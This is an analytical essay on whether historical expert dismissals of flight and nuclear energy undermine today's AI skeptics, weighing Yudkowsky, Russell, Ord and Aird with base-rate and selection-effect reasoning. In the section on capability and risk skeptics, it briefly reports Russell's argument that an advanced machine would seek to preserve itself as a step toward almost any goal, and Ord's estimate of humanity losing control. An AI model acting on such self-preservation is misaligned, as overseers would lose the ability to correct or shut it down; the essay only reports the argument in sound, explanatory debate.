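# Whether past mistaken dismissals count against today's AI capability and risk skeptics

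## What is the argument from past dismissals, and who makes it?

The argument from past dismissals starts from cases in which experts confidently declared a technology impossible, or many decades away, shortly before it arrived. The conclusion is that people who now doubt that very powerful or dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is coming are probably wrong too, or at least deserve less trust than their credentials suggest. The argument relies mainly on three cases. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the hope of drawing power from atoms "moonshine", and a day later the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told colleagues that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and in 1942 he supervised the first one. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly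 for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

If the skeptics are right, work on preventing an AI catastrophe can wait, perhaps for generations, so whether to start now depends partly on how far to trust them. Three well-known writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell and Toby Ord, use the argument from past dismissals to say that the work should not wait. Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, observed that all three draw on the same small set of cases, and guessed that they had influenced one another.

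### How the three authors use the cases

Yudkowsky (2017), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* against waiting until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is visibly near before starting work on its safety. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Waiting requires someone who can see AGI coming, but Yudkowsky argued that even the people who built earlier technologies could not see them coming two or three years ahead, and that people further from the work did worse. He says some intellectuals still called heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights had flown, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

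He also explains these errors. Someone who says an invention is fifty years away usually means that they don't see how to do it. Not seeing how feels the same two years before the invention as it does fifty years before, so their estimate is weak evidence about the date. The date depends on what the best-informed people in the field know, but most experts judge by what they know themselves. Fermi had dropped his own doubts by three months before the reactor ran, because by then he knew everything anyone on the project knew.

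Experts also judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky suspects that Rutherford did this, as his generation split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with particles. Tools in machine learning improve quickly. Based on replies to an informal question on Twitter, Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier.

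Yudkowsky's most direct evidence about AI experts is an anecdote. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had no worked-out model to support their confidence about the coming decades, since people with a model that let them rule things out for ten years should easily be able to do so for two. This is suggestive, but his question was hard because it asked for the exact limit of what the field can do, and a person can be unsure where that limit is while having good grounds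 for thinking that AGI is well beyond it.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, brings in Rutherford at a different point in the argument, just after conceding in the opening chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019) that superhuman AI still needs several breakthroughs. He tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard to keep readers from taking that concession as a reason to relax. The problem of releasing nuclear energy, Russell writes, "went from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours", though it took another nine years before a reactor ran. He concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake", and applies this to colleagues in AI who have begun to deny that their field can reach its own long-term goals. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff while assuring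 the passengers that the fuel will run out first.

In a shorter piece for *Scientific American*, Russell implies the argument without stating it. He mentions people who think superintelligent AI will never happen, then turns immediately to Rutherford's remark and Szilard's idea.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the Fermi, Rutherford and Wright cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could destroy humanity's future. In the passage Aird quotes, Ord warns against claims that a technology is impossible or too distant to worry about. He agrees that confident denials by eminent scientists give us reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it", because "their track record just isn't good enough for that".

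More recent versions of the argument rely on AI's own history. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) write that AI researchers have overcome old obstacles "time and time again", and that most computer scientists in 2015 would have said ChatGPT-level conversation was thirty or fifty years away. This example is much closer to the present dispute than the Wrights' airplane, but it is a claim about what people *would have* said, which is weaker than a written forecast. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in a 2025 blog post, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the book draws lessons from the Wright brothers as well.

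In the same post, Aaronson admits that around 2008 he, like most of his colleagues, thought Yudkowsky's worries were "comically premature". He now thinks that anyone who pays attention to evidence should move toward Yudkowsky's view, though he is still much less confident of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares are.

### The premises

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. A fair reconstruction, with Yudkowsky's explanation included, looks like this:

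1. In several past cases, highly qualified people said with confidence that a technology was impossible or very distant, and it arrived soon afterwards.
2. Ignorance does not explain these errors, because the people who made them knew as much about the subject as almost anyone alive.
3. The errors had a general cause: experts tend to judge what is possible by what they can already see how to do.
4. Today's AI skeptics judge in the same way.
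5. Therefore, their doubts about powerful or dangerous AI should count for less.

In the passages above, Russell and Ord do not rely on premise 3 but argue directly from the record to the warning. Their version is simpler, but it depends more on the record, and so on how often confident dismissals fail compared with how often they hold up. Yudkowsky's version depends less on the record and more on psychology. If he is right about why Fermi and Wright erred, even two or three cases could illustrate a widespread mechanism. But relying on psychology makes his version more vulnerable at premise 4, because a skeptic can reply that their doubts rest on an argument about AI rather than on a failure to see how somebody would build it.

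### Base rates, reference classes and likelihood ratios

Three ideas from probability help in judging the argument, and a kitchen renovation can illustrate them. Suppose a family wants to know whether their builder will finish on time. They look at other kitchen renovations in the town, which form the reference class, the set of past cases with which they compare their own. If 30 out of 100 finished on time, the base rate is 30%, and that is a sensible estimate before the family knows anything specific about their own job.

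Three weeks in, the builder tells the family that everything is on schedule. Suppose builders say this in 90% of the jobs that will finish on time and 60% of the jobs that will finish late. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is then 90 to 60, or 1.5. Out of 100 jobs, builders would say it in 27 of the 30 that will finish on time and 42 of the 70 that will finish late. The family's estimate that their job will finish on time should therefore rise from 30% to 27 in 69, or about 39%. If builders said it equally often in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the family's estimate should stay at 30%.

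When an expert calls a technology impossible, the value of that statement as evidence depends on how often experts say this about technologies that are close, compared with technologies that are far away or will never come. Yudkowsky claims that experts say "fifty years" no matter how far away a technology is, which amounts to claiming that the ratio of these two frequencies, the likelihood ratio, is close to 1.

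The choice of reference class matters just as much. The family would get a different base rate if they counted only kitchens in old houses. Similarly, one can compare today's AI forecasts with those about flight and fission, where experts expected too little, or with past forecasts about AI, where they often expected too much. Russell himself recounts that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which launched AI as a field, thought a selected group could make a significant advance on one or more of its central problems in a summer. He also counts two AI "bubbles" that later burst. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, reports encountering the view that this repeated over-hype should shape expectations now. People who hold that view reason from past errors, as Yudkowsky does, but give the opposite advice.

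### Three conclusions of different strength

Readers can take at least three different conclusions from the same cases. In rising order of strength:

- (a) An expert's statement that something is impossible does not settle the matter.
- (b) Such statements deserve little trust.
- (c) The skeptics are probably wrong.

One clear example is enough to show that an expert's denial does not settle the matter. Saying that such denials deserve little trust means claiming that experts in general are almost as likely to dismiss a technology that is near as one that is distant. Aird similarly argues that even if all the famous cases were clear-cut, they would be very strong evidence that an expert's denial is no guarantee, but only some evidence that such denials are often mistaken.

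The largest step in the argument, and an easy one to miss, is from "deserve little trust" to "probably wrong". Suppose someone thinks, before hearing from any skeptic, that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years. If the skeptics' statements turn out to be worthless as evidence, the estimate should stay at 20%. Raising it above 50% would take separate evidence that AGI is coming, or a demonstration that experts dismiss technologies more often when those technologies are near.

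Ord draws only the weakest conclusion. As he words it, an expert's denial is evidence against a technology, but not enough evidence when the stakes are this high. If a denial lowers the chance of some lethal technology from 20% to 5%, it is useful information, but 5% is still far too high to ignore. This part of his reasoning would hold even if experts were right most of the time.

Yudkowsky goes further, to the conclusion that confident statements about distant timelines deserve little trust. He stops short of calling them probably false. People who say "fifty years", he points out, "were saying 'fifty years' sixty years ago too", and some of them were right. His complaint is that nobody outside the leading project can tell the difference at the time, and he applies it to confident predictions that AGI is near as well. (His further claim, that no agreed warning sign will ever come, is a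 separate one.)

Russell's position is somewhere between the two. "Foolhardy" is a strong word for a bet that might well succeed, and it suggests distrust of anyone who makes it. But Russell immediately adds that success in AI is not certain and that he thinks it quite unlikely within the next few years, and he asks only that people prepare. The title of his *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) does call skeptics wrong, but he reaches that verdict by answering their arguments one at a time and does not mention Rutherford there.

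The strongest conclusion is stated outright only in an adage, the first law of the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong", and that when such a scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right. The blog Slate Star Codex opened its *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020) with the law and half-jokingly applied the part about possibility to Russell, noting that he says superintelligent AI is possible.

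### Capability skeptics and risk skeptics

The word "skeptic" covers two kinds of doubt about AI. A capability skeptic doubts that AI will soon do some task, or that it will match or exceed people generally. A risk skeptic doubts that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, whatever they think of its capability.

Russell's article contains good examples of dismissals of both capability and risk. On capability, he cites a report from AI100, a body that publishes studies of AI and its future, which stated that no race of superhuman robots is "on the horizon or probably even possible". On risk, he cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook and held that AI systems will have no destructive drives "unless we build these emotions into them". LeCun's argument does not depend on AI remaining weak, so if it is sound, it applies to a system of any ability.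 Russell thinks it is unsound because a machine would seek to preserve itself as a step toward almost any goal, but that objection also has nothing to do with timelines.

Some people doubt the risks of AI because they doubt that it will become highly capable soon. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He dismissed the danger because he thought the technology was too far off.

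Ord's own estimate shows where the two doubts enter. In an interview, *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%. Multiplying the two gives his figure of 10% for the whole risk. A capability skeptic might cut the first number to 5%, which brings the total down to 1%. A risk skeptic might keep Ord's 50% and cut the second number to 2%, which also gives 1%. The two skeptics would agree on the total risk but disagree about both probabilities behind it. The flight and fission cases bear directly only on the capability skeptic's doubt, because Rutherford, Fermi and Wright doubted that a thing could be done, or done soon, and were not assessing whether it would be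 safe.

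## Do the flight and fission cases show what they are said to show?

All three cases look less clear-cut when studied closely. Aird examined each in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, working largely from the footnotes of Ord's book, and concluded that they are weaker evidence than Ord and Yudkowsky imply, though still evidence. Historical sources support his conclusion about Rutherford and Fermi. They also contain a better example of a failed dismissal that is not among the cases usually cited.

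### Rutherford and "moonshine"

Rutherford made the remark on 11 September 1933 in Leicester, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He was talking about experiments like the one John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had done in his Cambridge laboratory the year before, when they fired protons from an accelerator at lithium and split its nuclei. Each split gave off much more energy than the proton had carried, but almost every proton missed. The historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) report in *Nuclear Fission* that about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, and that each hit released some 17 million electron volts. Even at only 20,000 electron volts per proton, the beam would have used over 100,000 times the energy it produced.

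Reports differ on how sweeping Rutherford's remark was. *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Badash and colleagues quote a more careful version, in which he called it moonshine to say that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Two days after the talk, the *Otago Daily Times*, in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), told readers in Rutherford's native New Zealand, without those limits, that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. The short version on the quotation site Today in Science History has no time limit either.

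The remark was correct about proton beams. Europhysics News (2011) likewise notes that it holds for a single reaction, and that only a chain reaction changes the conclusion. Rutherford's mistake, if he made one, was to generalize from the methods he knew to all methods, and by January 1936 he had stopped doing so. In a public lecture that month, he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy.

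The story that Szilard found his answer overnight is also doubtful. Ord concedes in a footnote that historians debate when Szilard had the idea and how much of the puzzle he had solved. In the account by Badash and colleagues, Szilard first took Rutherford a different scheme, a chain reaction using protons and alpha particles (helium nuclei). Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything, and Szilard later told a friend that he had been "thrown out" of the office. The historians suggest that this rebuff may have turned Szilard's mind to neutrons. If so, he is unlikely to have made the discovery the morning after the speech.

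Szilard then had the principle, but he knew of no element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, which he needed to make it work. His patent applications, which began in the spring of 1934, relied on beryllium, which does not work. At the end of 1938, with indium ruled out as well, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A month later he read about the fission of uranium and cabled London to ignore the request. This is hard to square with Russell's line that the problem went from impossible to "essentially solved" within a day, since Szilard himself was ready to give up five years later.

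Ord says in a footnote that Rutherford's pessimism irritated Szilard and set him looking for a way around it. Aird thought this made the forecast's failure less surprising, because the forecast had helped to bring about its own refutation. A commenter on the post replied that it makes technology look *less* predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery. If dismissals regularly had this effect, the commenter added, experts would be most wrong about exactly the dangers they ruled out most firmly. Aird largely conceded the first point. On the second, he expected that dismissals occasionally backfire in this way, but that ordinary error, plus some weak tendency to be right, usually matters much more.

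The commenter is right about predictability. But a forecast can have bad consequences and still have been reasonable at the time, and the argument from past dismissals works only if the experts judged badly.

Rutherford also may not have believed what he said. The historian of science John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford played down atomic energy to postpone a terrible weapon. Some evidence fits this account. In 1916 Rutherford told a public meeting he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defense.

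Other evidence counts against Jenkin's explanation. Rutherford once assured an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that he slept soundly and that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". After Szilard's visit, he told the first person he met in the corridor how astonished he was, which looks like real exasperation. Badash and colleagues attribute the moonshine remark to irritation with wild speculation. Their explanation is simpler, and Jenkin's remains a conjecture.

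If Jenkin is right, Rutherford made no failed forecast. Ord replies that the public statements of leading authorities would still have been untrustworthy. Aird accepts this only where experts plausibly have a reason to hide what they think, and that restriction seems correct. To apply the case to AI skeptics, someone would have to show that the skeptics are concealing their views.

### Fermi's ten percent

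By January 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. They did not know whether the split released further neutrons, which a chain reaction would require. Szilard thought the matter urgent and asked his friend Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, what Fermi thought of it. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reproduces Szilard's recollection of what followed.

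Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction could perhaps be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if a doctor told him he had pneumonia and a ten percent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

Fermi's 10% estimate may not have been wrong at all, though he seems badly wrong when the number is left out. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the things to which they give a 10% chance happen, and likewise for every other figure. Someone who correctly gives a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated possibilities should expect two of them to come true, and has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. So one such event does not show bad calibration, especially when people retell the story because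 the event happened. Had Fermi meant one in a thousand, the outcome would count much more heavily against him, because the chance that at least one of twenty such possibilities comes true is about 2%. As Aird says, judging Fermi as a forecaster would take a larger and unbiased sample of his predictions.

A commenter called the exact figure a distraction. Less than four years before running the first reactor, Fermi thought a chain reaction was more likely impossible than not, which shows that he lacked most of the information needed to settle the question. This is a good argument that new technologies are hard to forecast, but it doesn't show that Fermi forecast badly or give any reason to trust the optimists of early 1939, who lacked the same information. In March and April of that year, experiments in Paris and New York supplied the missing facts by showing that each fission released between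 two and four neutrons.

The same commenter had a better point about communication. Most listeners take "remote possibility" to mean much less than 10%, so an accurate estimate phrased that way can mislead them almost as much as a wrong one. If scientists who privately believe 10% say "remote" in public, people can't tell from their public statements whether a technology may be close. Aird agreed that this is a real problem, and noted that one can get a number by asking, as Rabi did.

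### Was Fermi's doubt reasonable in 1939?

Yudkowsky had raised a harder question in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* about where Fermi got the ten percent. As far as he knew, no physical reason made a chain reaction improbable. Nobody had demonstrated one, but nobody would have expected to by then even if it was possible, and discovering that it was impossible would have meant learning a new fact of physics. He suspected that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter and had made the number up, and would have said one percent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. He also said, from memory and without a source, that Fermi had called nuclear energy fifty years off about two years before the first reactor.

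There was a physical reason for doubt, and good physicists found it persuasive. Otto Frisch, who had worked out with Lise Meitner what happens when uranium splits, heard the idea of a chain reaction from a colleague in Copenhagen. According to Badash and colleagues, he concluded that there must be too few neutrons to sustain one, because otherwise the world's uranium deposits would no longer exist. Rutherford had made the same argument to Smithells about the ancient planet.

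The argument fails because slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Ore in the ground therefore doesn't sustain a chain reaction, and a reactor built from natural uranium needs very pure materials and something to slow the neutrons down. Nobody had yet established uranium-235's role when the argument was made. Bohr proposed it in February 1939, and confirmation took another year.

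Yudkowsky soon partly reversed himself. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), he accepted that every route to nuclear weapons, including plutonium, plausibly depended on the Earth having enough uranium-235. If so, they came close to being impossible, and Fermi's ten percent "may have actually been justifiable". Yudkowsky still could not see why the figure should be ten percent rather than two or fifty.

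He had also claimed that Szilard and Rabi assigned higher probabilities than Fermi did. But in his recorded answer, Rabi accepts Fermi's ten percent rather than giving a higher figure, and argues that it is plenty given the stakes. The exchange fits Ord's cautious conclusion well, because Rabi's point would hold even if Fermi's estimate was exactly right. In 1933, Rabi had been among the American scientists who told the press that they agreed with Rutherford.

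Yudkowsky's remaining nuclear example, that most of the world first heard of atomic weapons through Hiroshima, is mostly about secrecy. Aird pointed out that the American project was a wartime secret and that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programs. Before the secrecy began, the prospect of a bomb was "common knowledge", in the words of Badash and colleagues, and newspapers discussed atomic power within days of the announcement of fission. Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Aird that AI research may also be closed by the time it matters most. The analogy would then be apt, but it would give a reason to expect that outsiders will be surprised and wouldn't bear on whether informed experts judge badly.

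### Wilbur Wright and the lists of flight denials

The Wright case rests on a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". Ord cites no earlier evidence. Aird suggests three ways the story might mislead. Wright may have made it up to make his achievement seem greater, he may have misremembered it as a better story after seven years, or he may have said it in a burst of frustration rather than as a forecast.

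A commenter objected that these are only speculations, and that Aird had found no evidence against Ord and Yudkowsky's reading of the story. That is fair, but Wright carried on with the work and flew two years later, which gives some support to the third reading. And even if he meant every word, he said it once, in private, to his own collaborator, so it has little bearing on how far to trust a forecast that an expert publishes and defends.

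The remark does fit Yudkowsky's psychological version of the argument, since a discouraged inventor complaining to his brother is a good example of someone who cannot yet see how to do something, but it does not show how common such errors are.

Besides Wright, Ord mentions a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away, but gives no examples. Yudkowsky links to an unsourced list of quotations. Aird searched for the first and last quotations on it. The first appeared genuine, but he found the last only on inspirational web pages. Lists like this circulate widely, and *Overconfident Pessimism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends six lists of failed negative predictions as a corrective for people who are too quick to call things impossible.

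Some of the famous denials have a source. The physicist Lord Kelvin, declining to join the Aeronautical Society in a letter of December 1896, wrote that he had no faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning. People usually quote him as saying "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", a blunter sentence that they date to 1895 without naming a place of publication. The astronomer Simon Newcomb published his doubts in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901 and again in *The Independent* in October 1903, less than two months before the Wrights flew. In the first article he held that carrying even one man through the air at will would take some new metal or new force. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine crashed, the *New York Times* guessed in an editorial that success might take between one million and ten million years.

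Newcomb's articles are the best evidence here, because he gave reasons and published the articles under his own name before the event. In his letter, Kelvin expressed a lack of faith but did not claim that flight was impossible. A journalist wrote the editorial. Neither Kelvin nor Newcomb built flying machines. Their denials are well sourced, but both men were eminent in other fields, so ignorance of the subject could explain what they wrote. Wright had the right knowledge, but his prediction has the weakest source.

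### Corrections and excuses

One commenter's reply to Aird applies to all the cases. The commenter doubted that the cases were more flawed than the average twentieth-century expert prediction, and complained of "too many degrees of freedom", because with enough effort one can always find some reason why a failed forecast was not a serious one. People might later excuse today's experts in the same way. Yudkowsky had similarly warned in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* that people can justify almost anything if they look hard for excuses and then stop questioning them. Aird thought the commenter had a point, but replied that he had only called the cases less clear than advertised, not worthless.

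The danger is real, but it is smaller when Aird's correction relies on a qualification in the original statement than when somebody supplied the qualification after the forecast had failed. Rutherford qualified his claim in 1933, since he was discussing proton beams and at least one report had him limiting the claim to present knowledge. Fermi's ten percent comes from the same recollection as his "remote possibility", so anyone who relies on the phrase has to accept the number too. That recollection is Szilard's, which makes the Fermi story secondhand, a weakness Aird raises only against Wright. Jenkin's theory of a deliberate deception and the suggestion that Wright was merely venting are both later guesses, which a defender of the argument may reasonably set aside.

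### What survives

Rutherford's remark is still an example of an expert who was right about the method he was considering but, at least in the popular version, spoke as though there were no others. Fermi's is still a lesson in asking for numbers and taking a 10% chance of disaster seriously, but it is not a failed forecast. Wright's is an illustration, and Newcomb's shows that a distinguished scientist can be wrong in print about a field close to his own.

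Niels Bohr's case is stronger than any of these. In January 1936 Bohr, one of the leading nuclear theorists, told the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become", referring to practical nuclear energy. He spoke publicly, within his own field and on the basis of a detailed theory. Less than three years later, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence of fission. Bohr exclaimed "Oh, what fools we have been!" when Frisch explained it to him.

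Badash and colleagues note that physicists already had the measurements to see that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, yet nobody seems to have considered it. This is close to the mistake Yudkowsky describes, because Bohr had the relevant facts and still took the lack of a visible route as a sign that the goal was far off. The discovery of fission did not end such dismissals at once. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible when he first heard of it, though within hours of seeing it on an oscilloscope he was talking about bombs. In 1939, most nuclear physicists still thought that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation.

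But other eminent scientists got it right. Lev Landau said in 1934 that a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons would be all anyone needed to release atomic energy. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions at the Nobel ceremonies in 1935, and Frederick Soddy had been warning about atomic energy since 1903. In 1933, when reporters asked for reactions to Rutherford's remark, the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and said he would keep trying. Physicists in the 1930s disagreed about atomic energy, and the famous quotations come from one side.

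## Can selected cases tell us how often confident dismissals are wrong?

Even if every famous case were as solid as Bohr's, people would still have found these cases by looking for failures, and that limits what the cases can prove more than their small number does. Aird guessed that Ord and Yudkowsky had searched for failed forecasts to support their point, remembered some from earlier searches of that kind, or picked suitable ones from a larger stock they already knew. Any of these would mean that a forecast made the list because it had failed. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way people choose cases depends on how the cases turned out.

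### Searching for errors and sampling them

Aird explained the problem in a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting?*. Our evidence, he wrote, is roughly that people who went looking for experts' mistakes about technology found four (he counts the wartime development of nuclear weapons as a separate case). They would have been almost as likely to find four if experts' forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time, so the four cases help very little in deciding between those two possibilities.

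Suppose experts have made 1,000 confident dismissals, and someone reads them all and picks out the ones that were wrong. If each dismissal has a 1% chance of being wrong, we should expect about ten errors, and the probability of finding at least four is about 0.99. If each has a 99% chance of being wrong, we should expect about 990 errors, and finding at least four is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 0.99, or about 1.01. Someone who initially thought the two error rates equally likely should, after learning that the search found at least four errors, give the higher rate a probability of 50.3%.

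Now suppose that someone draws four of the 1,000 dismissals at random, without knowing how they turned out, and all four prove wrong. The probability of this is 0.01 to the fourth power, or one in a hundred million, if the error rate is 1%, and about 0.96 if it is 99%. The likelihood ratio is about 96 million, which would persuade almost anyone that the higher rate is the right one, even though the four failures could be the same ones as in the previous example.

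A search can still rule out very low error rates. If experts erred only once in a thousand dismissals, someone who searched 1,000 dismissals would find four or more errors only about 2% of the time, so finding that many would favor an error rate of 1% over one of 0.1% by about 50 to 1. But this depends on how many dismissals there were to search. With 10,000, an error rate of 0.1% also produces about ten errors, so finding four would be very little evidence against that rate. Nobody knows how many confident dismissals experts have made since Kelvin's or Rutherford's day.

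Aird also saw a hint that pointed the other way. If experts were nearly always wrong, clear failures should be common, yet all three authors used the same few unclear cases, which is weak evidence that clear ones are hard to find. Aird called this speculation and said an active search would be better. Copying seems the more likely explanation, as he also thought, because anyone who looked could have found Bohr's lecture and Newcomb's articles.

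### When a few cases are enough

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Aird that even hand-picked examples are useful if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and airplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important advances surprised almost the whole world, and the next one has at least a 2% chance of doing so too. Kokotajlo added that both might be in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%.

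Kokotajlo's figure works as a minimum. Looking for surprises cannot inflate it, because he divides by the whole list, including the 98 advances he has not checked, and checking them could only raise it. But whoever draws up the list has to ignore how surprising each advance was, and people may remember an advance as important partly because it surprised everyone. The two cases also have to be real surprises, which is doubtful for nuclear weapons.

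Kokotajlo's figure also measures the share of surprises only among technologies that arrived, so it cannot show how often a technology arrives after experts have dismissed it. A 2% chance of being caught unprepared by something as consequential as nuclear weapons is a good reason to prepare, and Ord's argument requires only that. But it is hardly a reason to think the skeptics are mistaken, because a minimum of 2% is compatible with almost any error rate.

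Another commenter defended small samples in general, with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone with no idea how heavy a gram is can't say whether a jelly baby weighs a tenth of a gram or a thousand grams, but learning the weight of one taken at random from the packet eliminates most of that range. The commenter felt that finding confident claims that a technology was very far off, when it was really months or even days away, had likewise greatly narrowed the range of theories that seemed plausible.

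People can learn more from the first data point than from any later one. Someone who knows nothing about experts' error rate might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If one randomly drawn dismissal then proves wrong, that person's best estimate of the rate rises from 50% to 67%, and the probability they assign to a rate below 10% falls from 10% to 1%.

But the jelly baby was taken from the packet at random. If someone had picked out the heaviest one instead, its weight would show how heavy jelly babies can get, but very little about the average. The famous dismissals are like the heaviest jelly baby. They show that experts sometimes make such mistakes, but are a poor basis for estimating how often. Aird accepted the point about small samples and revised his post to say more clearly that an unrepresentative sample is a bigger problem than a small one.

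### Dismissed breakthroughs and dismissed failures

Suppose a historian went much further than Ord or Yudkowsky and showed that experts had at first dismissed every one of the ten greatest technological breakthroughs. If the same experts dismissed 1,000 proposals altogether, and only those ten succeeded, then their dismissals were wrong 1% of the time. The argument from past dismissals depends on this figure, the probability that an idea succeeds given that experts dismissed it. Histories of invention mostly contain evidence about the probability that experts dismissed an idea given that it succeeded, which is 100% in this example, because few people write books about ideas that went nowhere.

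The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Broca's Brain* (1979) that people laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. His point was that some geniuses were laughed at, but this doesn't imply that everyone who is laughed at is a genius.

Clarke's first law holds that distinguished elderly scientists are "very probably wrong" when they call something impossible, which implies that well over half of such denials fail. Clarke supported the law with examples of failed denials and did not count the ones that had held up. In the example of the ten breakthroughs, every breakthrough would seem to confirm the law, even though 99% of the denials were correct.

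The same example shows that experts' dismissals can be nearly always right and still be worthless as evidence. Suppose that the experts also welcomed 510 proposals, all of which failed. Ten of the 1,510 proposals then succeeded, or about 0.7%, compared with 1% of the dismissed ones, so a dismissal was, if anything, a slightly good sign. People would have been justified in ignoring these experts, but betting on an idea *because* the experts had dismissed it would still have lost 99 times in 100, since nearly all proposals fail whatever experts think of them.

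Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about scientific theories. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, to argue against the view that a theory's success shows it to be at least roughly true. Under the pessimistic induction, such failures are a reason to expect that today's successful theories are also false. Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that this neglects the base rate, as Worrall recounts in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*. If false theories once vastly outnumbered true ones, many successful theories would have been false even if success was a good sign of truth. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, discuss the same charge against both the pessimistic induction and the main opposing argument, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories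 were not roughly true. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* illustrates the charge with numbers. If one theory in a thousand is true, and 95% of true theories succeed but only 5% of false ones do, a successful theory still has only about a 2% chance of being true. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replied that the objection wrongly assumes the theories were drawn at random. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) offers a different defense, that the argument concerns only "well-established" theories, which amounts to choosing a narrower reference class.

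### What a real count would take

To measure how often confident dismissals are wrong, a researcher would have to collect them without knowing how they turned out. The researcher could, for example, read every volume of a few scientific journals from 1900 to 1940, record every statement that some technology was impossible or very distant, and only then check what happened. Ideally, one person would select the statements and another would judge the results.

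The researcher would also need counting rules, because the cases already discussed could be counted in more than one way. One rule would have to define expertise, so that it is clear whether an astronomer such as Newcomb counts as an expert on flight. Another would have to specify whether people who repeat a mistaken dismissal, like the American physicists who echoed Rutherford in 1933, add to the number of mistakes.

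We need a rule for classifying how confident each dismissal was, because a dismissal can turn out wrong without having been a bad forecast, as in the case of Fermi's ten percent. Statements like his allow a 10% chance of being wrong, so a 10% failure rate among them would be no fault, but the same rate among statements made with 99% confidence would show serious overconfidence.

Each dismissal also needs a deadline. Wilbur Wright's fifty years would have ended in 1951, but a claim that something is impossible has no end date, so later events can refute it but never finally confirm it. The longer the researcher waits, the more of these claims will have failed. The researcher could solve this by setting a fixed period, for example by checking whether the technology arrived within thirty years of the dismissal.

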